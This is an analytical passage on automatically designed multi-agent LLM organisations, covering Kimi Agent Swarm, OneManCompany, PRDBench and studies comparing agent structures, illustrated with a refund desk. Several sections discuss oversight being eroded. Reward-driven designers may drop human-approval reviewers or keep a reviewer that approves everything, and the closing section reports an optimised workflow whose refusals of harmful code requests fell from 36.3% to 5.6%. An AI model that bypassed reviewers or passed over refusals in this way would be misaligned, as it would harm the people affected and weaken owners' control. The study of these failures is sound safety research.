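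An owner can read the document and see what each round changed, which is impossible with a model's weights. Owners need to check these changes because a principle that helps on a benchmark can be wrong elsewhere. For questions that require long web research, one revision replaced yes-or-no checks with weighted scores that accept partial evidence. That is sensible for research, but on the refund desk it could let a $250 refund through without the owner's approval because the rest of the request looked fine.

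### A commercial model that creates its own sub-agents

At least one major developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has released a model trained to design organisations of agents. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a feature called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a task into parts and creates sub-agents with roles such as fact-checker to work on them in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey published in May 2026, lists it as the only industrial system in its sample whose developer openly reports training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Code can also use sub-agents, but the survey does not treat this as evidence of such training.

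According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, only the orchestrator learns, while the sub-agents keep their original abilities. This makes credit much simpler to assign, because any lasting improvement must come from the orchestrator. However, the orchestrator can only learn to make better use of the sub-agents it has, a limit that MetaAgent-X tries to remove.

An orchestrator in training tends to fall back on doing tasks one at a time. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* describes how Moonshot counters this with a reward that favours parallel work early in training and the quality of the result later.

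The performance figures come from Moonshot AI itself, which claimed up to 100 sub-agents and a run time up to 4.5 times shorter than with a single agent. The company now advertises up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for *Agent Swarm*, which it offers with the newer Kimi K3.

*SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test from August, suggests that the number of agents is a poor guide to speed. It measures how many sub-agents run at once on average, and how much time this saves compared with running the same work in sequence. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Sub-agents save little time if they repeat each other's work or wait for one another. Moonshot's newer models may do better. It announced K3.1 Pro in October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

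### What the reward leaves out

None of the rewards described here includes a term for permissions, separation of duties or human approval. A designer paid only for task success has no reason to keep a reviewer that does not raise the score. Let p₀ be the success rate without the reviewer, p₁ the rate with it, and c whatever the reward deducts for the extra time or cost. The reviewer earns its place only if

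p₁ − p₀ > c.

If the reviewer doesn't affect the results and the reward doesn't penalise extra time or expense, training gives the model no incentive to keep or drop the reviewer, which may disappear by chance. Once the reward does penalise them, training pushes the model to drop it.

The training signal for a reviewer on the refund desk is very weak, even though the reviewer may save the shop more money than any other agent. It might catch one fraudulent request in 500, which raises the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, while a success rate averaged over four runs is typically off by up to 25 points. The reward also counts a fraudulent $5,000 refund as one failure, the same as a $5 mistake.

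Training can also strengthen checking when checking improves the answers. During the reinforcement learning of MetaAgent-X, the share of designs for AIME 2024 with a solver and a critic rose from 39% to 70%, while the share with several solvers and a judge fell from 44% to 11%. This shows how far training can change which checks an organisation contains. It wasn't a loss of safety, because a judge that picks between maths answers is not a safeguard. Researchers have measured such losses when they selected structures for performance alone.

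If a developer rewarded the designer for including a reviewer, much as MetaAgent-X rewards correct formatting, the designer could earn that reward with an agent called "Reviewer" that approves everything. It would be safer to put the reviewer outside the part of the organisation that the designer writes, and to reject any design that bypasses the reviewer.

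## OneManCompany: hiring, reviewing and dismissing agents during the work

OneManCompany, a research system from April 2026, keeps changing its organisation while the work goes on, whereas a trained designer finishes learning before its organisation starts work. OneManCompany's agents divide up projects, recruit other agents from a market, review the results and rewrite the company's procedures. They can also dismiss an agent whose work keeps failing.

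### The company and its market

The human owner is the CEO, whereas in Paperclip the CEO is an agent. A few founding agents exist before the first project. An executive assistant receives the CEO's requests, an HR agent handles hiring and evaluations, and a chief operating officer (COO) plans and assigns the work. OneManCompany's *The AI OS for One-Person Companies* adds a sales chief. The COO does most of a meta-agent's job, because it decides which agents do what and in which order.

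Every agent has two parts. The Talent is its portable identity, which consists of its instructions, skills and tool settings. The Container (called a Vessel on the project's website) is the environment that runs the agent and handles its task queue, retries, time limits and messages. All Containers have the same interface, so a Claude Code session and a simple script can work in the same company.

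The system also controls which of the company's tools each agent gets. For example, all agents can read files, but only reviewers get the code-review tool, and sending e-mail requires explicit permission. The software includes only the permitted tools in the model's input. On the refund desk, the intake agent would not see the payment tool, though if it ran on Claude Code it might still reach other services through the terminal.

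New agents come from the Talent Market. According to OneManCompany's *Hiring & Talent Market*, the CEO can ask for one in a single sentence, and the HR agent searches the market. Some Talents are established open-source agents that the developers repackaged by hand and tried on reference tasks. Others start from a written persona, often from a public collection of more than 140, and the software adds suitable skills from an online marketplace. If neither kind exists, the software assembles the persona and skills on demand. The CEO chooses from a ranked shortlist, where about a fifth of the candidates are assembled on demand.

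The checks behind the "verified AI employees" advertised on the home page seem light. OneManCompany's *How to Package Your Agent and Publish to Talent Market* describes user ratings and a scan of the author's repository, but doesn't explain what the scan looks for. An agent assembled on demand has no ratings yet. Authors can also charge a salary per million tokens, so they earn more if their agents are wordy.

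### One project from request to delivery

One of the developers' demonstrations includes a failed result and its repair. The CEO asked for a web street-fighting game with polished graphics and smooth animation, and gave a tester's e-mail address.

The company recruited a game developer that runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and an art designer that runs on Gemini 2.5 with an image generator. The COO then divided the project into subtasks, assigned each one to an agent, and scheduled the programming after the art. The designer drew the character standing, walking, kicking and getting hurt, and the developer built the game from these images.

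The human tester found that the software had not cut the sheets of images into separate frames properly, so the animations displayed incorrectly. The executive assistant and the COO decided to write the designer a new skill for cutting sheets into frames. The designer redid the images, the developer put them into the game, and the company delivered the game again.

The developers describe this cycle of planning, doing and reviewing as a tree search. The COO writes one plan, the agents carry it out, and if a reviewer rejects a result, the COO plans that part again. Unlike AFlow, the system does not score several plans and keep the best. The developers acknowledge that success then depends on the judgement of the human who asks for changes and decides when to stop.

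The demonstration also shows a weakness in the reviews. A task cannot start until the results it depends on are marked "accepted", so the faulty images must have been accepted before the developer began. The fault became apparent only when a person tried the game.

### When a task counts as done

The software stores a project as a tree of tasks and subtasks, with extra links for tasks that must wait for each other. A task v can start under this condition:

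ready(v) = v is pending, and every task that v depends on is accepted or finished.

A separate rule settles when a task is resolved:

resolved(v) = v is accepted or finished, if v has no subtasks
resolved(v) = every subtask of v is resolved, otherwise.

The second line leaves out reminders and review requests, which the software also stores in the tree. Suppose the refund desk has a task for the week's 400 requests, with one subtask for each. If only 399 are resolved, the weekly task stays open, so the COO cannot drop a difficult request and report that the week is done.

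When an agent finishes a subtask, it marks it as completed, and a supervisor then accepts or rejects it. The developers claim that no result moves on without a supervisor's approval. But according to OneManCompany's *Task Management* guide, the software automatically accepts simple tasks on completion, and the guide's example labels all five subtasks of a puzzle game as simple. The guide also describes the COO reviewing the output of subtasks. An owner could test whether simple subtasks are reviewed by planting an obvious mistake in one and seeing whether it gets rejected.

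Three limits keep a project from running forever. The owner can change all of them.

| What the system limits | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of one task | 3 | The task goes to a higher supervisor |
| Running time of one task | 1 hour | The software marks the task as failed |
| Total cost of the work | No default stated | The work pauses |

A failed task can run again a limited number of times before it also goes to a supervisor.

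The first two limits apply to single tasks, and nothing limits how many subtasks the COO may create, so the budget has to limit the project as a whole. If the budget is B and every task costs at least ε, no more than about B/ε tasks can run before the pause. For example, a $10 budget with a minimum of one cent per task allows about 1,000 tasks. OneManCompany's *Cost Tracking* advises owners to check costs while a project is running but does not mention an automatic pause, so an owner should test this limit too.

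The developers guarantee that work ends in bounded time and cost, provided the outside programs obey the time limit. Even then, if work is paused or referred to a higher supervisor, the project stays unfinished until somebody acts, and the human CEO may have to do so.

### Seven invariants

The developers list seven invariants for the way tasks run. In plain words, they are:

1. No chain of links leads from a task back to itself.
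2. Each agent works on at most one task at a time.
3. Scheduling a task twice has the same effect as scheduling it once.
4. After a fixed number of reviews, the decision goes to a higher supervisor.
5. Cancelling a task also cancels every task that depends on it, directly or through others.
6. Whenever a task is resolved, the software checks which waiting tasks can now start, so that it forgets none.
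7. After a crash, interrupted tasks return to pending, and the software reschedules whatever is ready.

Ordinary code can enforce all seven rules without analysing the work itself, but the rules as published don't prevent every deadlock. Suppose the COO splits "release the game" into "test it" and "upload it", and mistakenly makes "test it" wait for "release the game". The parent and the subtask then wait for each other. Both links run from the parent to the subtask, so the graph contains no circle and the first rule allows them.

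The system also has a deadlock detector, but it reacts only when every task below the top one has ended or is blocked. It doesn't react here because "test it" is still pending. The software may catch this case in some other way. Reversing the links between tasks and subtasks before looking for circles would reveal it.

The rules for crashes could also let a task run twice. The developers write that the third invariant prevents this, but the seventh restarts tasks that were already under way. An agent that crashes just after sending a refund could therefore send it again, as could happen with the retries in Meta-Agent (2026).

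Even without these gaps, the invariants would only show that the work ends in an orderly way. Suppose an agent gets a subtask wrong with probability 0.2, and its supervisor misses 30% of wrong results but never rejects a correct one. Agents redo rejected work until the supervisor accepts it. An accepted result is then wrong with probability

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.07.

If errors are independent, a finished project with ten accepted subtasks has about a 49% chance of being correct throughout.

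In another demonstration, the company wrote a report on the week's hottest repositories for AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report took under ten minutes and cost $4.48. The developers checked every link and star count by hand and found them correct. But the report includes one repository with 4 stars and another with 2, too few to count among the week's hottest. Checking the facts would not reveal this mistake, which was in the choice of repositories.

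The invariants also don't cover whether the company is allowed to do something. In a third demonstration, it turned two episodes of the television series *Peaky Blinders* into an illustrated audiobook with animal characters, and the CEO asked it to keep the original story and famous lines. None of the seven invariants requires an agent to check whether the company has the rights to them. On the refund desk, an unauthorised payment of $5,000 could move from pending to finished without breaking any of the invariants.

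### Evaluations, dismissal and new procedures

Agents in OneManCompany learn by rewriting text, while their models stay the same. After each task, an agent reviews its decisions, tools and obstacles and adds a summary to its log. After a one-on-one meeting with the CEO, it revises its working principles.

At the end of a project, the COO collects self-assessments from all the agents that took part. It compares them with the number of retries, the reasons for rejections and the resources used. It then writes feedback for each agent and new standing procedures for the company. For example, a procedure might require a review of the interface between two programs before anyone connects them. In later projects, the software adds these procedures to what the relevant agents read.

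The COO's evidence could easily favour lenient reviewers. A reviewer that approves everything causes no rejections or retries and uses little money, so its habits may look worth copying. A fraudulent refund that the shop discovers a month later would not appear in any of these figures.

The HR agent evaluates each agent every three projects on the quality of its finished tasks, how often its work passes review, and how well it works with others. An agent that fails three times in a row goes on a performance improvement plan, with coaching, adjusted tasks and closer supervision. If it fails once more, the software removes it, and the company can recruit a replacement. OneManCompany's *Performance Reviews* describes a somewhat different system, with quarterly scores, a probation period, and promotions that bring more trust.

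Under the rule of three failures and one more, an agent can't be dismissed before its twelfth project. It will usually last much longer. Suppose it fails each evaluation with probability f, independently of the others, and a pass ends the improvement plan. The expected number of evaluations before four failures in a row is

(1/f⁴ − 1) / (1 − f).

For f = 0.6, this is about 17 evaluations, or 50 projects. For f = 0.2, it is 780 evaluations, or more than 2,300 projects. The rule therefore protects good agents from bad luck, but it also keeps poor agents for a long time. If the payer sends money to the wrong account, the owner should withdraw its payment key at once, regardless of its evaluations. Replacing the agent may not help much, because the new Talent could run on the same model.

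The next table shows which steps need a person.

| Step | Who decides | Does a person have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring from the market | The HR agent proposes candidates | Yes, the CEO chooses |
| Dividing and assigning the work | The COO | No |
| Accepting a subtask | A supervising agent, or the software | No |
| Changing working principles | The agent itself | No |
| Changing standing procedures | The COO | No |
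| Dismissing an agent | The HR agent or the software | Accounts differ |
| Accepting the final result | The CEO | Yes, in normal use |

The April 2026 description of the system makes dismissal automatic, while OneManCompany gives the CEO the final decision on promotions, improvement plans and terminations.

The CEO has a say when an agent joins and when the company delivers, but not when the agents' instructions change in between. A reviewer that the CEO approved in April might work under quite different rules by June. The CEO could discover this only by rereading the agent's principles and the company's procedures.

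### The PRDBench result

*Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRDBench, a set of 50 Python software projects. Each project has a requirements document of about 100 lines. One project is a program that chooses sites for delivery centres to supply McDonald's restaurants in a Chinese province. The projects have 1,258 test points in total, and a judge model runs the tests and scores the results. In a comparison with human scoring, the judge agreed on about 92% of test points.

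OneManCompany's developers report a success rate of 84.67%, which is 15.48 points above the best baseline. The 50 projects cost $345.59, or $6.91 each. The table compares the result with some of the baselines, which the developers took from Fu and colleagues. The last column gives the score after a second round, in which agents could repair their programs using the judge's feedback.

| System | Model | First attempt (%) | After feedback (%) |
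|---|---|---|---|
| OneManCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84.67 | – |
| Minimal agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.19 | 56.40 |
| Minimal agent | GPT-5.2 | 62.49 | 69.00 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 62.09 | 65.02 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.65 | 70.25 |
| Minimal agent | MiniMax-M2 | 17.60 | 24.75 |

The developers define the success rate as the percentage of tasks completed. A single run of 50 tasks can only give a multiple of 2%, so it could not produce the reported 84.67%. Three runs could average 84.67%, but the developers mention only one total cost. The baselines are average pass rates on the tests, and the 84.67% is probably one too.

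An average pass rate is a poor guide to how many projects were finished. Each project has about 25 test points. If each point passed independently with probability 0.85, fewer than 2% of projects would pass all their tests. If the failures were concentrated in a few projects, the share could be close to 85%. Complete delivery was rare in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), where the best of 11 combinations of model and scaffold fully delivered 14.0% of 43 requests for changes to existing company software.

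### What explains the lead

The lead is probably too large to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference would be about 8 points in the worst case, where every project either passed or failed completely. The actual error should be smaller because most projects pass some of their tests and all the systems worked on the same projects.

It's much less clear that the organisation produced the lead. OneManCompany's three specialists ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, while the best baseline used the older Sonnet 4.5. Among the minimal agents, which had the same simple tools, first-attempt scores ranged from 17.60% to 69.19% depending on the model. Scores also depended on the scaffold, with Sonnet 4.5 scoring 12.5 points lower in Claude Code than in the minimal agent. A different model or scaffold could alone produce a gap about as large as the one the developers report. OneManCompany's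 software engineer also had an added plugin.

Another possible explanation is that the company had more chances to repair its work. OneManCompany received no feedback from the judge, but Fu and colleagues give agents the test plan with the requirements, so a reviewer in the company could check the program against it. Claude Code gained 13.6 points from a single round of feedback, so a single agent that tested and repaired its own work on a budget of $6.91 might do about as well as the company. But the minimal agent with Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.8 points in the second round, and Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to repairs that broke working parts of the program.

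The benchmark hardly tests hiring during the work. The HR agent recruited all three specialists, a software engineer, an architect and a code reviewer, at the start of the first project. If they stayed for all 50 projects, the result mostly reflects the performance of a fixed team. The schedule would allow 16 evaluations over those projects, but the developers don't report any dismissals. They also don't state whether lessons from early projects carried over to later ones, which would have given the company an advantage that the baselines lacked.

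The developers attribute the lead to changing the plan during the work, having supervisors approve results, and using different kinds of agents. They did not test the system with any of these removed, and they acknowledge that they have not measured what the evaluations and retrospectives contribute. A better experiment would start with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6, with the same plugin and budget, and then add, one at a time, the fixed team, the reviews, and hiring during the work.

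It's also hard to tell whether the company was expensive. The OneManCompany paper says that PRDBench has no cost data for the baselines, but Fu and colleagues do report token counts and a chart of performance against price. On the first attempt, the minimal agent with Sonnet 4.5 read about 4.2 million tokens per project and wrote 45,000, while Claude Code read 6.5 million and wrote 32,000. The OneManCompany paper gives only the dollar cost of its own run, so its token use can't be compared with theirs.

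Outside software, the evidence consists of demonstrations without a comparison. In the most ambitious one, three recruited agents surveyed research on world models for robots, which predict what will happen in a robot's surroundings. The company produced 17 documents, including proposals for three research projects, in less than an hour for $16.26. The developers report that all the cited papers exist and that one proposal is new, but they do not mention an independent assessment. They list the lack of systematic tests outside programming as a limitation.

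They also warn that running a whole company may cost too much for simple requests, and have added a mode in which the CEO can send a task to a single agent. This mode would probably suit most refund requests.

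## Does the shape of the organisation matter? A controlled comparison

OneManCompany differed from its baselines in more than its organisation. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to vary only the organisation. They gave nine models the same tasks, prompts and tools, and changed how many agents worked on a task and which of them could communicate. They designed the structures by hand, so the experiment doesn't test a meta-agent, but it does compare structures like those a meta-agent has to choose between.

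### Five structures on the same tasks

The structures were:

- a single agent, which does everything in one loop
- independent agents, where three agents work without contact and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them
- a centralised team, where an orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results over up to five rounds
- a decentralised team, where three agents debate for three rounds
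- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between the agents

The models came from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families and are now well behind the best available. A version of the paper from April 2026 covers six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The table gives average success rates in percent. (The figures without decimals follow from rounded percentage changes.)

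| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | – |
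| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The financial questions split easily into parts. In a centralised team, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. This raised the success rate by 28 percentage points, or 81% in relative terms.

The steps of a PlanCraft task have to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. The centralised team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The team's success rate was half the single agent's, and independent agents did even worse.

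A single refund request is more like the crafting task, because each agent has to wait for the one before it. The shop's 400 weekly requests can run in parallel, but the owner only needs several copies of the same agent for that.

The systems probably didn't use equal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues state that all of them had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but their settings allowed the single agent 10 steps, the decentralised team 27 and the centralised team's workers 45. They also report almost equal average success rates for the single agent and the centralised team (46.6% and 46.3%), but 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team. Together, these figures imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens. The gain on financial questions may therefore come partly from extra computation,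 and the loss on PlanCraft is more striking because it occurred despite that extra computation.

### Coordination and the spread of errors

The single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent agents took 11.4, the decentralised team 26.1, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for its own reasoning. Yet in a separate experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though total tokens kept rising. There is probably no single best size.

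Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a centralised team 4.4 times. This doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. A simpler measure compares the shares of failed tasks:

error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

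The average success rate was 37.0% for independent agents and 46.6% for a single agent. The ratio of their failure rates is 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18, so independent agents failed about 18% more tasks than a single agent. The ratio for the centralised team is 1.01, so it failed about as many tasks as a single agent.

The centralised team made fewer errors of some kinds. Its agents left out a fact they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. The hybrid, which had more complicated rules for communication, had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the centralised team. The independent structure was a weak design because its last step did not even include a vote.

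### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. The most important terms for choosing a structure are, in simplified form,

(0.040 − 0.236 × z) × log(1 + n),

where z is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations above the average. Adding agents helps only while the bracket is positive, so z must be below 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17. This corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The resulting rule is to consider a team if a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time, and otherwise to use one agent.

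The rule has some logic, since a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, but the 45% threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The benchmark with the largest gain lies below 45% and the one with the largest loss lies above it, but these two also differ in how easily the work splits up, which may be the real reason.

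The regression picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice, but these combinations came from benchmarks used in the fitting. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post by Kim and Liu (2026) on Google's research blog, describes the result as 87% of "unseen tasks", a much broader claim. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The regression predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%.

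| Model | Single agent (%) | Hybrid (%) | Best structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 40 | 48 |

The formula was wrong each time, and with GPT-5.2 the structure it selected did worse than a single agent. A meta-agent could use such a formula to decide which structures to test first, but it would still need to test them.

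### A test on customer service

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on work that closely resembles the refund desk. The experiment used τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and must follow a written policy. Yang and Shi compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that was the only one able to use the tools, and a policy advisor. They published their plan before running the experiment.

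Each team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. With GPT-5 mini in the shop, for example, the single agent succeeded in 76% of conversations and the team in 48%. In two combinations the single agent was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit for these two and the tied combination, the team at best matched the single agent, and in one case needed 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

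About a third of the team's conversations ended because the budget ran out. The database agent and the advisor didn't clearly prevent wrongful changes to the database, the mistakes a shop owner would worry about most. These occurred in 55 of the single agent's 1,950 conversations and 43 of the team's, a difference that could be due to chance. The team failed to make a necessary change in 268 cases, compared with 126 for the single agent.

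The team had a serious defect, though. The orchestrator planned changes without seeing the tool definitions, which only the database agent had. Only a quarter of its orders for changes went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. The results therefore show how badly a plausible organisation can perform, but a better one might do well. The results also depended on which model played the customer. With a different one, the team gained 10 points in the combination that had been a tie.

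### How often the design is at fault

The missing tool definitions were a fault in the design, and no worker agent could have corrected it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures to find out how common such faults are. For the first version, human experts examined five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). These fall into three groups: faults in the design and specification, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work or deciding when to stop. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version of the collection, with 1,642 runs from seven systems, labelled by a language model.

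*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the classification to agents that investigate faults, attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment and 23.5% to verification. These rates describe its own runs and may not hold for other systems. The system design group includes cases where an agent ignored explicit instructions, which looks more like a worker's mistake. These cases make up 11.8% of all failures, and without them the share for system design falls to about 32%. On the other hand, an agent that fails to ask for clarification counts as misaligned, even if its designer never told it whom to ask.

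Cemri and colleagues' work first appeared in March 2025, so its models are very old by now. Newer models probably follow instructions better, which would change the share of each type of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough to remove all these failures. But they also found that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough. A classification of failures shows where problems appear. Confirming a suspected cause requires a new run with that fault removed.

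### One agent with the same budget

A fair comparison should let the single agent spend as much as the team. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes to compare a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, including the cost of messages. For a chain of agents with L handoffs, the cost is roughly

(L + 1) × x + 2 × m × L,

where x is the number of tokens each agent uses for its own work and m is the length of a message. The factor of 2 is there because one agent writes the message and another reads it. If the three agents on the refund desk use 1,000 tokens each and pass on messages of 200 tokens, a request costs 3,000 + 800 = 3,800 tokens. The single agent in the comparison should get 3,800 tokens too.

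It could spend them on several attempts and a vote. Suppose one attempt decides 70% of requests correctly and costs 1 cent. If the errors are independent, a majority of five attempts is correct with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

A generated organisation that costs 5 cents per request and decides 80% of requests correctly would score 10 points higher than a single attempt, but 4 points lower than a vote among five attempts. In practice the gain from voting is smaller, because a model often repeats the same mistake across attempts.

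Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a single agent should have an advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that one agent in a team writes from C and passes on. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from. The single agent could always write the same messages itself and answer from them, so with perfect use of C it can do at least as well. The wrong average in the earlier example came from information lost in a message.

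Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving the single agent and each team the same budget of reasoning tokens. They report that the single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for a chain of agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception on one of the two benchmarks, where these teams scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%. But they found that Gemini's limits on reasoning were unreliable and could favour teams because teams make several calls.

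The inequality assumes that a model makes perfect use of what it reads, which real models don't do. A model can overlook a fact in a long document that a second agent given only the relevant page would notice. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up with a single agent when the material is long or full of distractions.

Fewer comparisons involve organisations that a program designed. Yang and Shi summarise one by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in which automatically generated organisations mostly did worse than a model that answers five times and takes the most common answer, even though they cost up to ten times as much. The exception was a set of very hard maths questions. Because the organisations had larger budgets, the comparison is strong evidence against the ones tested.

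*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports more favourable results. It used AFlow to generate 28,568 workflows for 26 kinds of puzzle. Workflows of small models averaged 89.1% on a navigation puzzle and 35.9% on magic squares, while the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 10.0% and 3.3%. These results show that a workflow can get much more out of small models. But GPT-5.4 had only one attempt at each puzzle, so it remains unclear whether a single agent with the same budget could do as well.

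*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested whether automatically designed workflows, including AFlow's, need several agents. One agent carried out all the roles in turn within a single conversation. It did as well as the separate agents or slightly better, and cost less because the provider could reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. Both versions beat hand-made workflows. This result applies only when all the agents use the same model, as they do in many generated organisations. The useful part of such a design may be its list of steps rather than its use of separate agents.

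### When to return a single agent

A team is easiest to justify when its agents can do something that one agent cannot do as well. Parallel work can save time even if it costs more, and separate contexts keep irrelevant material away from each agent. Specialisation helps if the agents have different abilities or tools, but giving the same model a new job title probably adds little. Mixing models can also lower performance. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams with mixed models scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model.

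Using separate agents can also limit the damage from a misleading input, which none of these comparisons measures. If one agent reads customers' e-mails, approves refunds and holds the payment key, a single misleading e-mail could affect all three steps. The owner may accept lower accuracy or higher costs to keep approval and payment apart. A meta-agent that separates agents for this reason should state it.

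A meta-agent can weigh these considerations only if it can return a single-agent design. AFlow and MetaAgent-X can return one or something close to it, while the Paperclip skill usually proposes several agents.

For a fair comparison, the meta-agent should also give the single agent the refund desk's full policy, the necessary tools and the same amount of money per request as the proposed team. Money is a better unit here than tokens, because the result can depend on whether you count the tokens an agent reads as well as those it writes. In a pilot run, Yang and Shi's single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If the meta-agent tries several teams and keeps the best, it should repeat the comparison on new requests, because the best team's score may be inflated by luck (the winner's curse).

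## What happens to safety when structures are selected for performance

A meta-agent that keeps whichever design scores best on ordinary tasks gets no information about how that design handles harmful requests. A design's structure can affect how it handles them even if the model stays the same, because the structure determines how many drafts the agents write, which agents comment on them and which draft the user receives.

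### A coding workflow that stopped refusing

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such an effect with AFlow in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. AFlow started with a single step in which the model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes an answer, and spent 20 rounds improving this workflow for the HumanEval programming problems. The researchers then tested the original workflow and the one with the best HumanEval score on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs. The table also includes a later attempt at a repair.

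| Response to harmful requests | Original workflow | Optimised workflow | Optimised, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The optimised workflow writes three programs independently, and an "ensemble" step picks one of them. Shao and colleagues hold this step responsible, because it tends to pick the more detailed program. In one case, it picked a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages as if it did.

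An owner who read the workflow would probably find nothing to object to, because each step looks harmless. Programmers often ask a model for several drafts and keep the most complete one. Every request in HumanEval is legitimate, so a refusal or a half-finished program always counts as a failure, and a step that passes over such drafts can only raise the score. When a request is harmful, the refusal is the best draft, but the same step passes over it.

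A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each draft is a refusal with probability r, and the ensemble step returns a refusal only if all k drafts are refusals. If the drafts are independent, then

refusal rate = rᵏ = 0.363³ ≈ 4.8%,

which is close to the measured 5.6%. But the drafts are unlikely to be independent. The same model answers the same request three times, with little randomness, so if it refuses once it will usually refuse again. If the three drafts always agreed, the refusal rate would stay at 36.3%.

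The ensemble step may therefore explain only part of the fall in the refusal rate. AFlow also rewrites prompts, and a new prompt could have made every draft more compliant. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to the ensemble step to pay attention to safety, the refusal rate recovered only 7.5 of the 30.7 points it had lost. Either the model mostly failed to follow the instruction or, as the prompt explanation would predict, there was often no refusal among the drafts to choose. Running the optimised prompts with a single draft would help to tell which.

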